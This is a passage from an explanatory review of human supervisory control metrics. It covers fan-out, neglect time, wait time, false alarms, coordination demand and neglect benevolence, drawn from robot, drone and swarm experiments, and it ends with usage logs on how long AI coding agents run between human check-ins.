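| Simple | 3 | 2.54 | 7.21 | 3.05 | 7.6 |
| Simple | 6 | 1.21 | 3.51 | 3.09 | 7.3 |
| Simple | 9 | 0.89 | 3.26 | 3.67 | 8.0 |
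| Bouncing | 3 | 4.44 | 13.54 | 3.51 | 13.3 |
| Bouncing | 6 | 3.11 | 9.60 | 3.10 | 18.7 |
| Bouncing | 9 | 1.97 | 5.76 | 2.94 | 17.7 |
| Bouncing | 12 | 1.82 | 4.42 | 2.51 | 21.8 |
| Bouncing | 15 | 1.62 | 4.04 | 2.53 | 24.3 |

Fan-out can fall even when the team gets about as much done, or more. When the simple robots went three times as fast, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, which means that people could not keep even one robot moving all the time, yet the team covered about as much ground as before. With bouncing robots, fan-out was almost two thirds lower at the highest speed than at the lowest, but the team covered nearly twice as much ground.

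Interaction effort for the bouncing robots also fell, from 3.51 to about 2.5. Olsen and Wood attribute this to the smaller number of active robots, which left people with less monitoring and switching to do. This fits their earlier suggestion that interaction time grows with team size. The experiment could not rule out that people also hurried because the robots were faster.

### Robots that can come to harm

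The robots in the races never crashed or broke down. Olsen and Wood expected that people would trust real robots less and give them shorter activity times, but that the formula would still hold. They also designed the task so that any moving robot was getting closer to its marker, which made activity easy to detect. They acknowledge that activity would be harder to detect in a more intelligent robot, which may have to move away from its goal to avoid a threat, and that people cannot always tell when such a robot is stuck.

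Crandall repeated the joystick and arithmetic experiment with seven people and a simulated robot. Shared control again led to better robot performance, but its advantage was 9 percentage points, compared with 22 on the real robot. Crandall therefore claims only that the general trends carry over, and warns against using the simulated curves for real robots.

An outdoor test showed a larger gap. *Reduction of User Interaction by Autonomy*, by Morfopoulos, McHenry and Matthies, describes experiments at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory with a small tracked robot called Urbie. One experienced operator ran it over two courses, an easy one on paved roads and a hard one with grass, a curb and two flights of stairs. The operator drove it directly on half of the eight runs. On the others, the robot could follow waypoints, avoid some obstacles and climb stairs by itself. The researchers logged every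 mouse click and drag.

The autonomous functions reduced the share of time the operator spent at the controls from more than 90% to between 26% and 30% on the easy course, and from about 80% to about 48% on the hard course. The remaining time did not count as neglect, because the operator never looked away from the screen. Urbie could not detect a drop such as a curb or a sunken planter, or tell that a car was moving, so it might have driven off an edge or into traffic at any moment. If all the remaining time had counted as neglect, one person could have run three such robots on the easy course.

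The robot therefore had a long activity time but almost no neglect time, so one operator could run only one robot. Researchers could not have learned this from the mouse log alone. Morfopoulos and colleagues did not try to measure how performance fell under neglect, because they could not risk the robot. The same problem applies to any machine that can do serious damage, since testing how long it can safely be left alone is unsafe unless researchers can find a realistic setting in which failures do no harm.

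Recent work on robot learning has measured much longer periods of independent work on real robots. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports how long a single robot ran by itself and how long a person spent intervening on each of four tasks:

| Task | Time running alone (seconds) | Time intervening (seconds) | Average operator load for ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 | 21 | 8.5% |
| Mouse | 1,909 | 45 | 23.6% |
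| Test Tube | 1,365 | 42 | 30.8% |
| Brush | 1,030 | 23 | 22.3% |

The last column is calculated from the times for a single robot, and nobody ran ten robots together. Dividing the time alone by the time intervening would give a fan-out of more than 100 for Disk and about 32 for Test Tube. The true figures would be much lower if someone also had to watch for robots in trouble, as Urbie's operator did. *Reverse to Advance* also cautions that an average load does not limit how many robots may need help at once or how long they would wait for it.

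## Experiments on waiting, false alarms and machines that depend on each other

The basic formula for fan-out assumes that the supervisor is never late and never attends to a machine needlessly, that no machine depends on another, and that early help is at least as good as late help. Researchers have tested what happens when each assumption fails.

### Adding wait time to the formula

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give two reasons why an unmanned aircraft in trouble might have to wait. It may be in a queue, because the supervisor is busy with another aircraft. Or the supervisor may have lost situation awareness and not have noticed the problem. Wait time (WT) is the sum of the two, and the formula treats it in the same way as interaction time:

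fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

An aircraft also waits while the supervisor works out what to do, but Cummings and Mitchell count that wait as part of interaction time.

For a machine with a neglect time of 12 minutes and an interaction time of 4 minutes, a wait time of 2 minutes cuts fan-out from 4 to 3, because 12/(4 + 2) + 1 = 3. The supervisor still has time for a fourth machine, since each cycle would last 18 minutes and helping all four would take 16. But each machine would work acceptably for only 12 minutes in every 18, compared with 12 in every 16 without the wait. The lower fan-out reflects this delay in getting help. Cummings and Mitchell intended the formula as an upper limit on team size, not as a prediction of the exact number.

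Wait time also changes with team size. If the 2-minute wait came entirely from queues, dropping to three machines might remove it, since three machines need only 12 minutes of help in every 16. The formula would then give a fan-out of 4 again. Anyone planning a team of three therefore has to measure wait times with three machines. Waits caused by unnoticed problems are less likely to disappear in a smaller team.

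### Twelve people with four aircraft each

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defenses. Nine of the 12 had some piloting experience, but none had operated military drones. The aircraft followed planned routes by themselves, and the supervisor had to change the plan when, for example, a new threat appeared or a commander cancelled a target. After at least an hour and a half of training, each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 of these replanning events and one with 13.

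The 12 people were divided equally among four levels of decision support:

- manual, which showed the schedule as a table
- passive, which showed it as a color-coded timeline
- active, which also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to relieve them
- superactive, in which the aircraft armed and fired by themselves unless the supervisor vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

The researchers reconstructed the waits from mouse clicks, aircraft positions, screenshots and notes. The ranges below come from *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer report on the same experiment. All figures are totals for a 30-minute session, not times for a single problem.

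| Reason for the wait | Average (seconds) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor working on the problem | 82 | 19 | 299 |
| Queue | 35 | 0 | 182 |
| Problem not noticed | 264 | 10 | 831 |

Waits caused by unnoticed problems were less frequent than the other two kinds but lasted much longer. They made up 63% of all waiting time in the sessions with 7 replanning events and 72% in those with 13. Typically, someone forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling its target, or let one fly into a threat area without redirecting it.

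These figures are inexact because the category of unnoticed waiting could include time when the supervisor had seen the problem and was still thinking about it. Mitchell and colleagues classed a wait as unnoticed if the supervisor was neither working on that aircraft nor about to turn to it after finishing with another. They also found that people with more unnoticed waiting tended to have lower mission scores (a correlation of −0.89). Part of that correlation comes from how the two were measured, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of wait time.

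People coped with overload in different ways. One person gave up on one of the four aircraft and left it circling for more than seven minutes, so it missed its three remaining targets, but kept two of the others close to their planned routes. Another tried to keep all four going and did badly with all of them. Fan-out does not measure this difference, which a commander would probably want to know about.

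### Aircraft that acted unless vetoed

In the sessions with 13 replanning events, including wait time lowered the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the decision support. The fall was smallest at the superactive level. These highly autonomous aircraft did not have to wait for anyone to tell them to arm or fire, but they still lost time because their supervisors did not notice when plans needed changing.

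Mitchell and colleagues conclude that there will be a limit to how many vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles become, because the person has to keep track of what is happening. Their evidence does not support so general a conclusion. Only three people used the superactive level, and their aircraft could not change their own routes. Aircraft that could reroute themselves would have left fewer problems for the supervisor to miss.

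The superactive group did best on several measures, including the mission score, but its members sometimes let an aircraft fire on a target that a commander had cancelled. Across all four levels of support, people made this mistake seven times in the harder sessions and once in the easier ones, even though a red message and a sound had announced each cancellation. The mistake seemed more common at the manual and superactive levels, but the cases were too few to be sure. Mitchell and colleagues attributed the superactive group's mistakes to complacency. Arming and firing took only about ten seconds, so destroying the wrong target added very little to wait time.

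The active level, which was meant to help people plan ahead, produced the worst results. Its users kept trying to fix busy periods that the computer predicted, mostly by asking for new deadlines, and lost track of what the aircraft were currently doing. In the harder sessions, they had significantly more unnoticed waiting than the superactive group. Cummings and Mitchell report that these users were not effectively controlling their four aircraft, which the basic formula did not show.

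With three people at each level, the percentages are rough, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalizing from so few. The simulation also compressed a mission of several hours into half an hour, which left people less time to notice problems, but the task was simpler than a real mission. The finding that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting is probably more reliable than the size of the fall in fan-out.

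Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which people's performance dropped significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Planners can check any fan-out against this threshold. In the example with a neglect time of 12 minutes and an interaction time of 4 minutes, a supervisor with three machines is already busy 75% of the time, so a cautious planner would assign only two.

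### Needless interventions

A supervisor can also lose time by attending to a machine that is doing fine. Elara and colleagues in Singapore studied this with real and simulated humanoid soccer robots. They use "false alarm" to mean any mistaken interaction, not only an alarm that goes off when nothing is wrong.

*Experimenting False Alarm Demand for Human Robot Interactions in Humanoid Soccer Robots* (Elara, Wijesoma and colleagues, 2009) introduced false alarm demand, a measure of the extra load from false alarms. It extended the neglect tolerance model to cover false positives (in the usual sense, helping a robot that did not need it) and false negatives (not helping one that did). When false alarms were common, the extended model estimated the robots' performance better than the original. The group then revised the fan-out formula in the same way. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric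 for Human Robot Interactions* (Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) reports that the predicted number of robots fell significantly in every case tested, under both joystick and semi-autonomous control.

In *Validating extended neglect tolerance model for human robot interactions* (Mohan, Wijesoma and colleagues, 2010), the same group compared two tasks and found more false alarm demand and poorer robot performance in the more complex one. So false alarms take up more of the supervisor's time on complex tasks, which already leave less time to spare. But these results come from one group working with one family of robots, so the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere.

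False alarms and unnoticed problems are connected, because a supervisor who checks more often finds problems sooner but makes more needless checks. Suppose that a machine runs for 12 minutes on average before it needs 4 minutes of help, gives no signal when it stops, and takes half a minute to check. If it is equally likely to stop at any point between two checks, the times work out as follows:

| Time between checks | Average wait before the supervisor notices | Time spent on needless checks per cycle | Attention demand | Fan-out |
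|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.25 minutes | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| 2 minutes | 1 minute | 2.75 minutes | 0.40 | 2.5 |

Fan-out here counts only the supervisor's time, with no penalty for late help. Checking twice as often shortens each machine's wait by a minute, but the supervisor can run two machines instead of three. If each machine reliably signalled when it needed help, the supervisor could skip the checks, the machines wouldn't have to wait for them, and fan-out would return to 4. An unreliable signal might bring no benefit, because the supervisor would have to respond to false alarms and still check for the problems it missed.

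### Robots that have to work together

The basic model treats all the time a supervisor spends away from a robot as available for other work. But if two robots are pushing a box, a supervisor who has just corrected one may have to go straight to the other to keep the box from turning. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh therefore divided neglect time into free time and occupied time, which is the time spent controlling other robots to keep them in step with the first. Coordination demand is the occupied share:

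coordination demand = occupied time / neglect time

Coordination demand runs from 0, when the robots need no coordination, to 1, when the supervisor has no free time. If a robot has a neglect time of 12 minutes and its partner takes up 3 of them, coordination demand is 0.25. The supervisor then has 9 minutes free, which is enough to help two other machines for 4 minutes each. Without the coordination, there would be time to help three.

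In *Assessing coordination overhead in control of robot teams*, Wang and Lewis tested the idea with two simulated robots pushing a box. Fourteen people with no experience of controlling robots tried three arrangements: driving both robots directly, giving waypoints to two identical robots, and giving waypoints to two robots of different types. They also had a simple matching task to do whenever they had time. Nobody did any matching while driving the robots directly, so coordination demand was 1. People giving waypoints had some free time, but less when the robots were of different types.

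One of the two robot types appeared in both waypoint arrangements. Its coordination demand was higher when it was paired with the other type, although neither the robot nor its controls had changed. A measurement made with one partner may therefore not hold with another.

The Pittsburgh group next tried looser cooperation, in which 19 people searched a damaged building for victims with six simulated robots. Three "explorers" had laser scanners and could build a map. Three "inspectors" had cameras and could find victims, but people could mark a victim's position only in an area that an explorer had already mapped. The explorers' scanners had a range of 20 meters in one arrangement and 5 meters in another. In a third, the range was 5 meters but each explorer automatically followed an inspector.

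Having the explorers follow automatically greatly reduced the inspectors' coordination demand. People also found slightly more victims than with the same scanners and no automatic following, though the difference could have been chance. With longer-range scanners, people found more victims than with shorter-range ones, and most of them thought coordination was easier, but the explorers' measured coordination demand went up. The researchers had expected this increase because a larger mapped area gives the inspectors more to search. A designer who tried only to minimize coordination demand would therefore have chosen the shorter-range scanners, with which people found fewer victims.

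A low coordination demand can also mean that the supervisor is ignoring some of the robots. One person's coordination demand was 0.19 for explorers and 0.06 for inspectors, partly because they ignored some of the six robots. Another person controlled two robots for the first five minutes and then never used them again. Across the experiment, coordination demand did not predict how many victims people found. The researchers thought that strategy, such as which areas people chose to search, mattered more.

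An earlier experiment from the group suggests that robots can help by dividing the work among themselves. In *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*, by Wang, Lewis and Scerri, 14 people searched for victims with three simulated robots. In the automatic mode, the robots explored on their own and avoided covering the same ground. In the other mode, they stopped after each command. People covered more of the building and found more victims in the automatic mode. They spent about as much time controlling the robots in both modes, but switched between robots more often in the automatic one. The robots could also plan their own paths in that mode, so the improvement may not have come from cooperation.

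The people who switched most often also found the most victims. Wang and colleagues think this is because a moving robot's camera passes each spot quickly, and anyone not watching at that moment can miss a victim. The robot could explore well by itself but needed a person to recognize victims, so a neglect time based on how much ground it covered would have been too long for the search.

### When helping early makes things worse

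In the basic model, a supervisor who comes back early wastes some time but does no harm. With robot swarms, coming back early can make the result worse. A swarm is a group of robots that follow simple rules based on their surroundings, and together they can flock or form a shape. If the supervisor changes the goal while the robots are still rearranging themselves, they may take longer to reach the new goal than if the supervisor had waited. Researchers call this benefit of waiting **neglect benevolence**.

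Suppose a swarm is halfway into one shape when its supervisor wants another. Switching immediately might take 10 minutes, because the robots are badly placed for the new shape. If the supervisor waits 2 minutes for them to settle, the switch might take 6 minutes, for a total of 8. In such cases, the supervisor needs to know the shortest useful period of neglect as well as the longest acceptable one.

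The best time to give a swarm a new command is hard to judge because it depends on how the whole group is moving. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (2015), Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues had people redirect a simulated swarm from one shape to another and compared their timing with the optimum. People learned to give the command at close to the optimal time, and did better when the display showed how far the robots had come towards agreement.

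The same could happen with an AI agent in the middle of changing a program. If someone interrupts it when it has updated only half the files, the program may not run, and fixing it could take longer than letting the agent finish.

### Person, machine or task

Unnoticed problems and needless checks depend mostly on the supervisor, although a good display or a reliable alarm can reduce both. Neglect benevolence depends on how the machine behaves after a command. Coordination demand depends on whether the task requires machines to act together and on which machines the supervisor pairs up. Time spent in queues also depends heavily on the task. In the aircraft experiment, it rose from 5% to 11% of all waiting when replanning events became more frequent.

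A team that replaces its machines with more autonomous ones therefore can't assume its other measurements will improve. The new machines may run longer between problems, but the supervisor may take just as long to notice each problem.

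## Whether neglect time describes the machine or its supervisor

Olsen and Goodrich originally proposed neglect time as the measure of a robot's autonomy, which assumes that neglect time is a property of the robot. But a period of neglect ends when the robot stops doing useful work or when the supervisor returns, whichever comes first. If supervisors often return before the robot stops, the observed neglect time depends on their judgment as well as the robot's ability.

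### Measuring neglect with nobody there

Olsen and Wood ran into this problem before their robot races, when they tried to measure neglect time without a user. They put a simulated robot at a random place in a maze, gave it a random goal, and timed how long it ran before it reached the goal or stopped making progress. The average was supposed to be the neglect time for that type of robot in mazes of that difficulty.

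More intelligent robots had longer times, as expected. But the times did not fit the fan-out formula, and videos of people using the robots showed that the times were consistently too long. When people saw a robot heading for a dead end, they regularly redirected it before it got there. They also did not trust the robots to get past small obstacles, so they set nearby goals that they thought the robots could reach. Olsen and Wood also had no good measure of how much of a robot's working time people spent attending to it, for example by watching a robot that would have managed without them.

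Some of this was good supervision rather than distrust. A user who turns a robot away from a dead end is supervising it well, because the robot would have kept moving but achieved nothing. In that case, the time measured without a user overstated the robot's ability. But setting a nearby goal for a robot that could have reached a distant one wastes some of its ability.

Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which fitted the formula better but did not measure the robot's ability alone. A new command also ends a period of activity, so a nervous user who gives commands more often shortens the same robot's activity time. Olsen and Wood acknowledged that both neglect time and activity time depend on the user's understanding of what the robot can do.

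Later researchers have not settled on one meaning of neglect tolerance. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020), a review, lists several interpretations. One concerns the machine's performance falling below expectation, and another is the time the machine operates without user intervention. These two give the same number only if the supervisor always returns exactly when the machine needs help.

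*Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) counts needless watching separately. Direct interaction time is the time a person spends instructing the robot. Indirect interaction time is the attention the person gives it afterwards, which depends on the robot's neglect tolerance and how much the person trusts it. Researchers can estimate trust with a questionnaire or with a model based on the robot's faults, productivity and awareness. Two people can therefore have different attention demands with the same robot without it being considered more autonomous for one of them.

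### Predicting how people run three robots

In Crandall and colleagues' experiments, the computer decided how long a robot stayed unattended, so operators could not shorten the measurements by returning early. The researchers then tested whether the resulting curves could predict what happens when people are free to divide their attention among three robots.

The curves came from thirteen people who had never driven the robots. Each did six five-minute sessions, guiding robots to goals in simulated mazes. The map showed an area only after a robot had explored it. Participants used point-to-point commands and a more automated method, called region of interest, in which the robot explored and planned its own series of waypoints. The mazes had three levels of difficulty, based on the number of dead ends.

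The researchers used these curves to predict how long each of the four possible three-robot teams would take to finish a task. The teams ranged from three point-to-point robots to three region-of-interest robots.

A second group of 24 people then ran the teams. There were three goals at a time, any robot could collect any of them, and a new one appeared whenever a robot collected one. Each session ended after nine goals. The researchers had between 9 and 15 results for each combination of team and difficulty.

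In the simplest mazes, the predicted times were close to the observed ones. In more complex mazes, teams made up mostly or entirely of point-to-point robots finished much faster than predicted. People had coped with the extremely high workload by changing their strategy. They stationed robots in different parts of the maze, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored any robot with no goal nearby. Crandall and colleagues call this a "zone defense". It worked because the robots could take over one another's goals, whereas the model assumed they were independent.

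Leaving a stationed robot alone was sensible because it was in position for the next goal, even though it was making no progress and, by the definition of neglect time, its supervisor should already have come back. How long people left a robot alone therefore depended on their plan for the whole team as well as on what that robot could do.

The predictions still put the teams in almost the right order. Where the predicted times were wrong, the model had also predicted that two robots would do as well as three, which was a sign that the supervisor would be overloaded. The method is therefore useful for choosing between designs, but less so for predicting what overloaded people will do.

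### The same robots in larger teams

Crandall and Cummings tested prediction more thoroughly by varying team size. Twelve people, ten of them students, directed teams of two, four, six and eight identical simulated robots. Each person did six eight-minute sessions, one with each team size and then two repeats.

The task was to remove objects from a maze before it "blew up" at the end of the session. The supervisor sent a robot to an object, and the robot planned its own route, which the supervisor could change. The supervisor then had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying the object on camera. After that, the robot could pick up the object and carry it out. The score was the number of objects removed minus the number of robots still inside at the end. An indicator beside each robot's button showed when the robot had reached its goal or needed some other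 instruction.

The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then leveled off. Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they fetched more from deep inside the maze. They also lost more robots than teams of two and four. Some supervisors misjudged how fast the robots moved, some underestimated how long it would take to find a city, and some had too many robots in use near the end. Teams of four to six did best overall, and the exact optimum depends on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

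Interaction time was only 2.34 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, but neglect time rose sharply with team size, even though the robots were the same. Crandall and Cummings measured neglect time from the end of an interaction until the robot reached its goal or the supervisor chose to return to it.

With only two robots, people had time to spare and tended to micromanage. They changed a robot's goal or route when it seemed to be behaving erratically, which ended the period of neglect early. When they had more robots, they paid less attention to small movements and more often let a robot run until it reached its goal. They also sent robots to more distant objects, which made the journeys longer. Neglect time therefore rose both because supervisors intervened less and because journeys were longer, and the experiment did not show how much each contributed.

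A longer neglect time did not indicate better supervision either. Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate which robot supervisors should have attended to at each moment. Supervisors chose the right robot less often as the team grew.

When supervisors return early, it is hard to work out the robot's ability from such records. Suppose a robot can always run for 12 minutes, but its supervisor comes back after 3 minutes half the time. The average observed neglect time is 7.5 minutes, although the robot never needed help before 12. Each early return shows only that the robot could run for at least 3 minutes. The usual statistical methods for records that end early assume that the early endings are unrelated to how well the robot was doing. That assumption fails here because people stepped in when a robot seemed to be in trouble.

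### Four predictions of fan-out

Crandall and Cummings next asked whether measurements from one team size could predict the best size, which they had found to be four to six robots. They applied each of four existing methods to the measurements from every team size.

| Method | Predicted fan-out | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | Rose with team size, reaching about 4 with eight robots | Cannot exceed the number of robots supplied |
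| NT / IT + 1 | Rose almost in proportion to team size | Neglect time rose with team size |
| NT / (IT + WT) + 1 | Fairly constant | Too low |
| Total performance at each team size | 3 from teams of two, four and eight, and 5 from teams of six | Usually too low |

Counting active robots suited Olsen and Wood's races, where people had more robots than they could handle. With only two robots, the average cannot exceed two, even if the supervisor could manage more. The method also counts a robot as active even when it is doing nothing useful.

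The basic formula (NT / IT + 1) gave a fan-out between four and six when the measurements came from teams of six or eight. With smaller teams, people returned to their robots early, so neglect time was short and the prediction was too low. To estimate the best team size well, a planner would first have had to try a team at least that large, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

Adding wait time to the formula made the predictions more consistent, because larger teams also had longer waits. Suppose a small team has a neglect time of 12 minutes, an interaction time of 4 minutes and no waits, for a fan-out of 4. In a larger team, neglect time might rise to 24 minutes and wait time to 4 minutes. The basic formula would then give 7, but the version with wait time would still give 24/(4 + 4) + 1 = 4. Crandall and Cummings see this as an argument for including how people divide their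 attention. But the predictions were consistent because the increases in neglect time and wait time offset each other, which might not happen with other robots or another task.

The fourth method, which Crandall and colleagues had used for teams of three, calculates the team's performance at each size and finds the size at which performance stops improving. The size it predicted was too small, which Crandall and Cummings attribute to its use of average times and scores instead of their full range. It also assumes that extra robots do no harm once performance has peaked, but the observed scores seemed to fall with more than six robots.

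Crandall and Cummings then built a simulation that included how people chose which robot to help and how long they took to choose. They ran it 10,000 times for each prediction. Its predictions were reasonably accurate for the team size used to collect the data and followed the general trend for other sizes. But they became less accurate the further the predicted team size was from the measured one, especially when the data came from teams of two robots. The simulated supervisor behaved the same with eight robots as with two, but real supervisors changed their behavior. Measuring several team sizes might solve this, but it would require larger studies.

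### Separating ability from estimate

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) divides neglect time into how long the robot can operate by itself, which the paper calls self-sufficiency, and how long the human thinks it can. Goodrich, one of the paper's four authors, helped introduce neglect time two decades earlier.

In the model by Perkins and colleagues, the robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, called potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below this limit as the gap widens between the robot's ability and the human's estimate of it. The researchers compared their model with the two most common ones in a study. Both older models overestimated fan-out, as the researchers had predicted, and the new model was more accurate.

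To test such a model, researchers have to measure the two quantities separately. Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025), in *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, describe two simulations they built for this kind of research. They had reviewed 17 earlier simulations. Only five controlled and measured how long an agent worked independently, and only one of those also isolated the time a person spent interacting with each agent.

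Their simulations are based on escape rooms, games in which players look for clues and keys to get out of a locked room before time runs out. In the first version, colored letters serve as keys, and a player directs several identical robots around a map to find them and deliver them to the right locks. Opening a lock can reveal more keys. A player could use just one robot throughout, but would not finish in time.

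The player can interact with only one robot at a time and, while doing so, estimates how long it will work independently. The player then returns to a view of the whole map, which shows paths projected from these estimates rather than the robots' actual movements, with timers counting down to when each robot should finish. So, unlike the people in Olsen and Wood's trials, the player cannot keep watching a robot after giving it a command.

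The computer can calculate how long each robot will really work, because the robots travel in straight lines at a known speed and take a known time to handle a key. It also measures actual fan-out by recording how many robots are active each second.

This makes the comparison exact, but also narrow. In such a simple world, the player mainly has to judge how long a journey will take. People may be much worse at judging whether a machine will misunderstand an instruction or make a mistake. The simulation also treats any activity as acceptable performance, so a robot carrying the wrong key to a lock counts as working.

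### Trusting a robot too little or too much

A robot's ability sets only an upper limit on how many robots a supervisor can keep working. Suppose again that a robot can work alone for 12 minutes, each interaction takes 4 minutes, and the robot keeps working during the interaction. Each interaction then produces at most 16 minutes of work, so even a supervisor who is always busy can keep at most four robots working on average.

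The next table compares three supervisors of such robots. Each returns to a robot when they expect it to need help and supervises as many robots as the basic formula allows for that return time.

| Supervisor's estimate | Fan-out from the return time | Average number of robots working |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 12 minutes | 4 | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 6 | 4 |

The supervisor who expects the robots to run for only 6 minutes trusts them too little. The robots never stop, but the supervisor spends 4 minutes on each visit to a robot that could have run for another 6. A formula based on the robots' ability would predict a fan-out of 4, which is too high for this supervisor.

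The supervisor who expects the robots to work for 20 minutes trusts them too much, because each one stops after 12 minutes and stands idle for 8. A formula based on the supervisor's return time gives six robots, but only four of the six are working at any moment. If only four robots are available, the average number working falls to about 2.7. Overestimating the robots therefore does more harm when there are no spare ones to make up for the idle ones.

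Trusting a machine too little or too much can make an older formula overestimate fan-out, depending on which time someone puts into it. Too little trust only wastes the supervisor's time, but too much can also let the machine do damage, which a count of active robots would not show.

Improving the robot also does not guarantee a higher fan-out. If the robot can work unattended for 24 minutes instead of 12, the limit rises from four robots to seven. But if the supervisor still returns after 12 minutes, only four will be working, and the observed neglect time will not change. Observed neglect time can also rise without any improvement in the machine, for example if the first supervisor learns to wait 12 minutes instead of 6. Records of AI agents working for longer could therefore reflect better agents or users who supervise them differently with experience.

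### Uncertainty and group commands

In a follow-up study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams*, Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025) tested the model in a new setting, where uncertainty came from the environment, the robots' behavior and their interactions with people. The model was again more accurate than the two older ones. It also remained bounded after the researchers corrected for measurement error, while the older ones did not. In the example above, the basic formula would give a supervisor who stayed away for an hour a fan-out of 16, although no more than four robots could ever be working.

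In the second escape room, robots can search for keys, carry out a series of tasks and plan routes around obstacles. Other traffic sometimes blocks their way, so the computer cannot predict how long a robot can work alone. If the player returns early, Perkins and colleagues add the time the robot has already worked to the time it would need to finish its planned path. A robot that has worked for 6 minutes and has 6 minutes of its path left gets a self-sufficient time of 12 minutes. This avoids treating the early return as a limit on the robot, but it assumes that the robot will not have to change its route. Perkins and colleagues note that the estimate may need correcting in heavy traffic.

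In the doctoral dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) reports three successive experiments in which the new model predicted fan-out significantly better than the older ones. Perkins concludes that fan-out depends on how well people's attention matches the robots' capability, not on autonomy alone. The experiments come from one research group, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks, but the distinction also explains why Olsen and Wood's early measurements were too long.

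The dissertation describes the human side as an "attentional strategy", which is broader than an estimate of what the robot can do. The broader term fits Crandall and Cummings's results better, because people with two robots may have returned early when they had nothing else to do, even if they believed the robots could continue. An early return is therefore weak evidence of distrust unless the supervisor has other work waiting.

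Perkins also extends the model to commands that direct a group of robots at once. If one 4-minute interaction sets three robots working for 12 minutes each, the upper limit in the earlier example rises from four robots to twelve. Perkins finds that large teams need group commands, but that these commands make it harder for the operator to monitor and direct individual robots. The operator therefore has less information for judging how long each robot can be left alone.

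## Usage records of how long AI agents run alone

AI agents are easier to time than robots because the software they run in logs every message and action. But the logs come from ordinary work rather than experiments, so people choose when to look away and when to step in.

### How long a turn lasts

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, which Anthropic suggests was because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people moved from hobby projects to narrower tasks after the holidays.

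Three other collections of logs allow a comparison. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied sessions that open-source developers had agreed to publish, and timed the turns in those that used Claude Code. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Jellyfish Research had data on Claude Code from companies that use Jellyfish's software.

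| Source | Median turn | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45 seconds | not given | over 45 minutes at its peak |
| Baumann and colleagues | 20 seconds | not given | 55 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues | 38 seconds | 44 minutes | not given |
| Jellyfish Research | 1 minute | 27 minutes | 94 minutes |

Jellyfish Research's method cannot record a turn shorter than one minute, so its median of one minute is the lowest possible. In all the sources, a typical turn ends within about a minute, but their figures for the longest turns differ by a factor of two.

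Neglect time is an average, and a few very long turns make the average much longer than the median. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the average turn lasted 4.3 minutes, almost seven times the median. Only one turn in a thousand runs longer than the 99.9th percentile, so that figure is a poor guide to how long someone can leave an agent on an ordinary task.

All these figures may miss the agents that people supervise least, such as those that companies run from scripts with nobody at the keyboard. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, excludes scripted use but describes it as a substantial share of activity.

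### What happens during a long turn

Turn length is closer to activity time than to the other robot measures, because it includes time when the user is watching. But an agent may spend much of a turn waiting. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, about 60% of the time went on running tools, such as the commands that build and test a program. The 4% of tool calls that took more than a minute accounted for 85% of tool time. Jellyfish Research looked at a few of the longest turns. One agent had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another was just repeating a scheduled check every ten minutes.

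An agent can do little damage while it waits for a test to finish, so an hour of waiting is less risky than an hour of changing files. Speed matters too, as it did for the slowed-down robot, because a slower model takes longer turns to do the same work.

Counting actions avoids both problems. In the Anthropic study of 400,000 sessions, each user message led to an average of about 10 actions, such as reading a file or running a command. The average was about 5 for users whom Claude rated as novices at the task and about 12 for experts. Much of this gap came from differences in the work. After the researchers adjusted for the kind of task, its value, the model and other factors, each step up their five-point scale of expertise went with only 9% more actions, or about 40% more from novice to expert. The remaining difference still supports Perkins and colleagues' view that the time a machine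 spends working alone depends partly on the person who directs it.

The software around an agent also sends it messages, such as reminders and scheduled prompts, and logs can label these as coming from the user, so a new turn does not always mean that a person has checked in. *TraceDance* (2026) separates the two kinds of message in a collection of real sessions. Users wrote 74.8% of the messages that started work in Claude Code, but only 30.8% in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. OpenClaw sessions averaged 22.2 tool calls, which is about 2 per incoming message but nearly 7 per message written by a person. Counting every incoming message as a check-in would therefore greatly underestimate how much OpenClaw does alone.

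### The time between turns

After a turn ends, the agent waits for the next message. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the median wait was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. In a larger set of logs reported on the project's website, SyFI's *TraceLab*, gaps of over an hour made up about 90% of all waiting time.

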